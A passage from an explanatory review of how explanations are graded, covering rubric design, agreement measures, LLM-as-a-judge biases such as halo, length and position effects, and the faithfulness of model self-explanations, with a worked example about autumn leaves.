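4. If it is a good justification, does it also contain emotional language or signs of the writer's attitude? If so, it is an argument, which is good if the writer's stance is clear.

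These rules are strict. One redundant sentence is enough to turn a well-supported explanation into a bad commentary.

To test the rubric, the researchers collected more than 26,000 explanations of answers to multiple-choice questions. The questions were about how a story continues, which logical fallacy a statement contains, what a passage means and what grade an essay deserves. Seven people and six language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose answers and explained their choices. Two experts and GPT-4o then graded 920 of the explanations.

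The two experts' agreement was .86 on the type of explanation and .878 on the individual criteria, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers designed their own measure, which gives partial credit, so these scores can be high even when the experts often chose different types. If one grader says "commentary" and the other says "justification", for example, they get 67%. One expert classed 221 explanations as arguments, while the other classed 422 that way. Their totals for each type imply that they disagreed about the type of at least 206 of the 920 explanations.

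A model could also do well on this measure while giving nearly every explanation the same label. Cohere's Command R+ classed 894 of the 920 explanations as justifications, yet its agreement with the experts was .83. To address this, the researchers added a second measure that penalises a model for overusing one label. Command R+ came last on it with .35, and GPT-4o came first with only .48.

The graders found few bad explanations. When a model's commentary was bad, it nearly always lacked conciseness (about 97% of cases for open models and 99% for closed ones), often because the model repeated details from the question. People's bad explanations mostly lacked coherence, though those by professional language assessors more often had faulty grammar. Most of the bad explanations were commentaries, but the scoring rules make this likely, since graders check six of the eight qualities at the commentary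 level.

Galvan-Sosa and colleagues deliberately excluded truth from their scoring criteria. They counted evidence as plausible if it fitted human reasoning and general knowledge, and they told the model graders to ignore whether the chosen answer was correct, so an explanation of a wrong answer can get full marks.

Their rubric is also designed for explanations of why someone made a choice, so it needs changes before it can be used for questions about the world. For example, an answer about why thunder makes a noise has no choice to state. The rubric also has no criterion for whether an answer addresses the foil, and coherence is the only criterion that comes close to covering explanatory gaps.

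### Invented reasons for recommending a film

It is risky to let a reader or a model judge an explanation's truth by general impression, as a study of film recommendations illustrates. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) used a program that recommends films by following links between them. It might recommend *Dark Water* to someone who has watched *Interstellar* because both are dramas.

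A language model then wrote explanations of the recommendations under 18 sets of instructions. Some sets included the actual chain of links, and others left it out. When the instructions also left out what the viewer had watched, the model made up a viewing history or a favorite genre.

Fourteen model judges rated all the explanations, and 216 people rated 100 of them, from five of the 18 sets. Both groups used a 5-point scale to rate their agreement with six statements, such as "I am satisfied with the explanation." The table gives the average rating across the six statements, with the rank in brackets.

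| What the writing model had to go on | People | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| The viewer is a layperson, and the aim is transparency | 3.63 (1) | 3.55 (2) |
| The same, plus the viewing history | 3.57 (2) | 3.54 (3) |
| The viewer is a layperson, plus the viewing history | 3.50 (3) | 3.47 (4) |
| The viewing history only | 3.49 (4) | 3.58 (1) |
| The actual chain of links only | 3.12 (5) | 2.61 (5) |

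People's favorite explanations came from a model that knew nothing about the viewer's tastes or how the program worked, so it could have described either accurately only by luck. The model judges preferred explanations based on the viewing history. However, the top four averages are within 0.15 points of each other in both columns, so their order doesn't mean much. More clearly, people and models both gave the lowest ratings to the only explanations based on the program's actual reason.

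Those explanations were also the shortest, at about 28 words on average. Across all the explanations that people rated, both people and models gave longer ones higher ratings, with rank correlations of .46 and .51. Both also gave higher ratings to text that was harder to read by the Flesch Reading Ease formula. The comparison therefore can't show whether the true explanations did badly because of their content or because they were so short.

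The participants were also judging recommendations for an imaginary viewer. People reading explanations of their own recommendations would probably notice if one mentioned their love of westerns and they had never watched one. Even so, the researchers recommend checking facts separately, because neither people nor models reliably notice when an explanation is false.

Individual raters agreed very little. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement with one another ranged from .04 to .11, depending on the kind of explanation. Of the models, Grok 4.1 Fast came closest to people's ratings, with an agreement of .45. This is higher than people's agreement with each other, presumably because the model was compared with people's average ratings. Wardatzky and colleagues suggest using models to narrow down a long list of explanations before testing the best ones on people.

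### Eight scores, but fewer than eight measurements

All 14 judges also rated the *recommended film* differently depending on how the explanation was written, although the film and the viewing history were the same. If one judgement can influence another like this, a rubric with many parts may measure fewer things than it appears to, as the 20 ratings in the Reddit study probably did.

*XAI-ARENA* (Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to rate explanations of predictions by machine-learning programs, such as a prediction that a customer would stay with a phone company. GPT-5.4 rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on eight dimensions while playing one of four roles, which ranged from a developer to an end user with no technical background.

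The ratings for clarity, simplicity and interpretability were strongly correlated, as were those for transparency and faithfulness. Actionability (how well the explanation helps someone decide what to do next) was more independent. The researchers describe the dimensions as "related but distinct".

Averaging the scores is a problem because some of the criteria overlap. GPT-5.4 rated how clearly the explanation was presented, how intuitive it was to understand and how understandable it was overall, which are nearly the same question. An average of all eight scores therefore gives ease of understanding about three times as much weight as actionability.

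Overlapping scores also add little information. If *n* scores have the same spread and every pair correlates at *r*, their average varies as much as the average of

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

uncorrelated scores. If three scores correlate at .8, to take an illustrative figure, the result is 3 ÷ 2.6, or about 1.15. The three scores together are then worth little more than one.

Some of the correlation may come from the study's design. GPT-5.4 gave lower ratings for clarity, simplicity and interpretability when it played the end user, and the role accounted for 60% to 71% of the variation in each. If the researchers pooled the roles, these three ratings would correlate even if they were unrelated within each role.

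Another possible cause is the *halo effect*, in which a grader's general impression affects the scores for separate qualities. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested 12 models as graders of student essays and found that scoring each quality in a separate request halved the halo effect. People show it too, and there was no credible evidence that the models were worse than trained human graders. *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for grading with rubrics, also uses a separate request for each criterion, requires a reason for every verdict, and allows the judge to reply that it can't assess a criterion. Separate requests won't help, though, if two criteria mean the same thing.

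Fleischhauer and colleagues also asked 48 people to rate four of the explanations on eight dimensions. Across the 32 average ratings, people's ratings correlated with GPT-5.4's at .69. The correlation could be high simply because people and GPT-5.4 both gave some dimensions higher marks than others, whichever explanation they were rating, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.4 can tell which explanation people will prefer. The correlations for single dimensions ranged from 1.00 for simplicity to −.89 for actionability, but each is based on only four explanations, so they are not very informative either.

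### Whether judges follow the rubric

A well-designed rubric helps only if the judge follows it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a test on 1,000 health conversations in which researchers reversed the meaning of a criterion but left the conversation and answer unchanged. The judge's verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 17% of cases with the model Gemma and 32% with Llama. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reports that judges' scores can also change when researchers reverse the numbering of a scale but keep the description of each level the same.

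Judges also differ in how strict they are. In Sunkavalli's study, all the models' scores correlated about equally well with human scores (.47 to .56), but their averages differed by as much as 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Upgrading to a newer version of a model shifted scores by up to 133 points. A score of 700 therefore means little by itself. Sunkavalli recommends calibrating each judge on 30 to 100 essays that people have already scored. Averaging repeated scores from the same judge makes them more stable but not more accurate.

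Automated judges seem to grade much better when they have a reference answer. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), small, cheap models graded exam answers about as well as expensive ones when the rubric included the official answer, and they showed no bias towards longer answers. Without the rubric, scores rose and the judges disagreed more. Most why-questions have no official answer, but a rubric can at least list the steps that a complete explanation needs.

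### Length and order

A longer explanation may get a higher score because it explains more or just because it is longer. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates these causes by testing whether judges prefer answers with added filler and whether they prefer complete answers to truncated ones. All five judges preferred the complete answers, but three also favored filler, while Claude slightly marked it down.

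*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes two common ways to correct for length. Researchers can estimate how much length affects the judge's choices, then calculate how often each model would win without that effect. They can also compare only answers of similar length.

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) tried the second method on summaries of 200 science articles. At first, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons in which the judge picked a winner, although the winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. The researchers then set a word limit for each article. Telling the models the limit didn't work well, so a program counted the words and sent each summary back until it was within 10% of the limit. The longer summary then won only 57% of the time.

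Once length was controlled, the order of the summaries became a bigger problem. Judges compared each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. When they had to pick a winner, they chose the summary in the same position both times, and so reversed their verdict, for 24% to 53% of pairs. Random choice would do this for half the pairs. Allowing ties and having judges consider each criterion before deciding reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. None of the four judges was among the strongest current models, but running each comparison in both orders is an easy precaution with any judge.

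These biases matter more when developers try to maximise the score. In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) studied a public ranking of systems that answer questions and point to supporting sentences. Among newer systems, the official score was more weakly correlated with people's ratings, and in some cases negatively correlated. This fits *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. The evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers had human ratings for just ten of the submitted systems.

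### An illustration: two answers about autumn leaves

Suppose a twelve-year-old asks, "Why do leaves change color in autumn?" and wants to know why they don't just stay green. The answers and ratings below are made up to illustrate how a rubric might work. The first answer is fluent and is 70 words long.

> Autumn color is one of nature's most spectacular transformations. As the days shorten and the nights grow cooler, deciduous trees begin to prepare for winter. Deep within each leaf, the chlorophyll molecules essential to photosynthesis undergo progressive degradation. As this intricate biochemical process unfolds, whole forests take on magnificent shades of gold, orange and crimson. It is a vivid reminder of how closely trees follow the rhythm of the seasons.

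The second is plainer and has 50 words.

> Leaves look green in summer because they contain chlorophyll, which is green. In autumn the days get shorter, and the tree stops replacing the chlorophyll that breaks down. This reveals yellow and orange pigments that were already in the leaf. Some trees also make a new red pigment.

Before scoring the answers, the grader lists the steps that a complete answer needs. For the question of why leaves change color in autumn, the steps are that chlorophyll is green, that the leaf loses it in autumn, and that other colors then show through or the tree makes them.

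| Criterion | Fluent answer | Plainer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses the foil (leaves staying green) | Yes | Yes |
| Gives a fitting mechanism or function | Yes | Yes |
| Leaves no gap | No | Yes |
| Is true | Yes | Yes |
| Suits the reader | No | Yes |
| Total | 3 | 5 |

Both answers address the foil, because a leaf that stayed green would have kept its chlorophyll. Both also give a mechanism, which is what this child wants. But the fluent answer doesn't mention that chlorophyll is green or where the other colors come from. A grader unsure whether this is a gap could try to explain why a leaf turns gold using only the answer. Follow-up questions helped people see through jargon in a similar way. "Progressive degradation" is also poor wording for a twelve-year-old.

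The plainer answer does at least as well on every criterion and better on two, so it wins however much weight each criterion gets.

Now suppose that adult readers rate their overall satisfaction out of 7 and give the fluent answer 5.6 and the plainer one 5.1. This could easily happen, since people often prefer longer and more polished answers. These ratings reverse the order, and they don't show that the preferred answer is missing a step.

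A badly designed rubric could have the same result. Suppose it added three overlapping criteria, such as elegant, vivid and engaging. The fluent answer might meet all three and the plainer one none, so the fluent answer would win by 6 to 5. Requiring answers to be true and free of gaps would prevent this.

Comparing answers of equal length would also help. The first and last sentences of the fluent answer don't explain anything, and without them it has 46 words, close to the plainer answer's 50. Readers can then no longer favor it for its length, and the missing step is probably easier to notice. They may still prefer its style, so this removes only one source of bias. Cutting can also make an answer worse. Deleting the plainer answer's first sentence, for example, would create the same gap that the fluent one has, so it is fairer to ask for about 50 words from the start.

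### When a model explains its own answer

A grader can check an explanation of autumn leaves against what is known about leaves. But when a language model explains why it gave a certain answer, what needs explaining is the model's own behavior, and readers' ratings can't show whether the explanation is *faithful*, meaning that it describes what actually led to the answer. Schuff and colleagues imagine replacing a system with one that works differently while keeping its convincing, faithful explanation. Readers would find the explanation just as convincing, but it would no longer be faithful. Model judges can't determine faithfulness by reading the text either. Fleischhauer and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's ratings of faithfulness with a test that removes the inputs an explanation ranks as most important and measures how much the prediction changes. The two were almost unrelated (−.13), although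 the ratings did correlate with how stable the explanations were when the inputs changed slightly. Even experts who study the inside of a model can be misled. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe two research teams whose explanations of the same model both seemed valid but contradicted each other. Testing faithfulness requires experiments on the model itself, such as changing something the explanation cites as a reason and checking whether the answer changes too.
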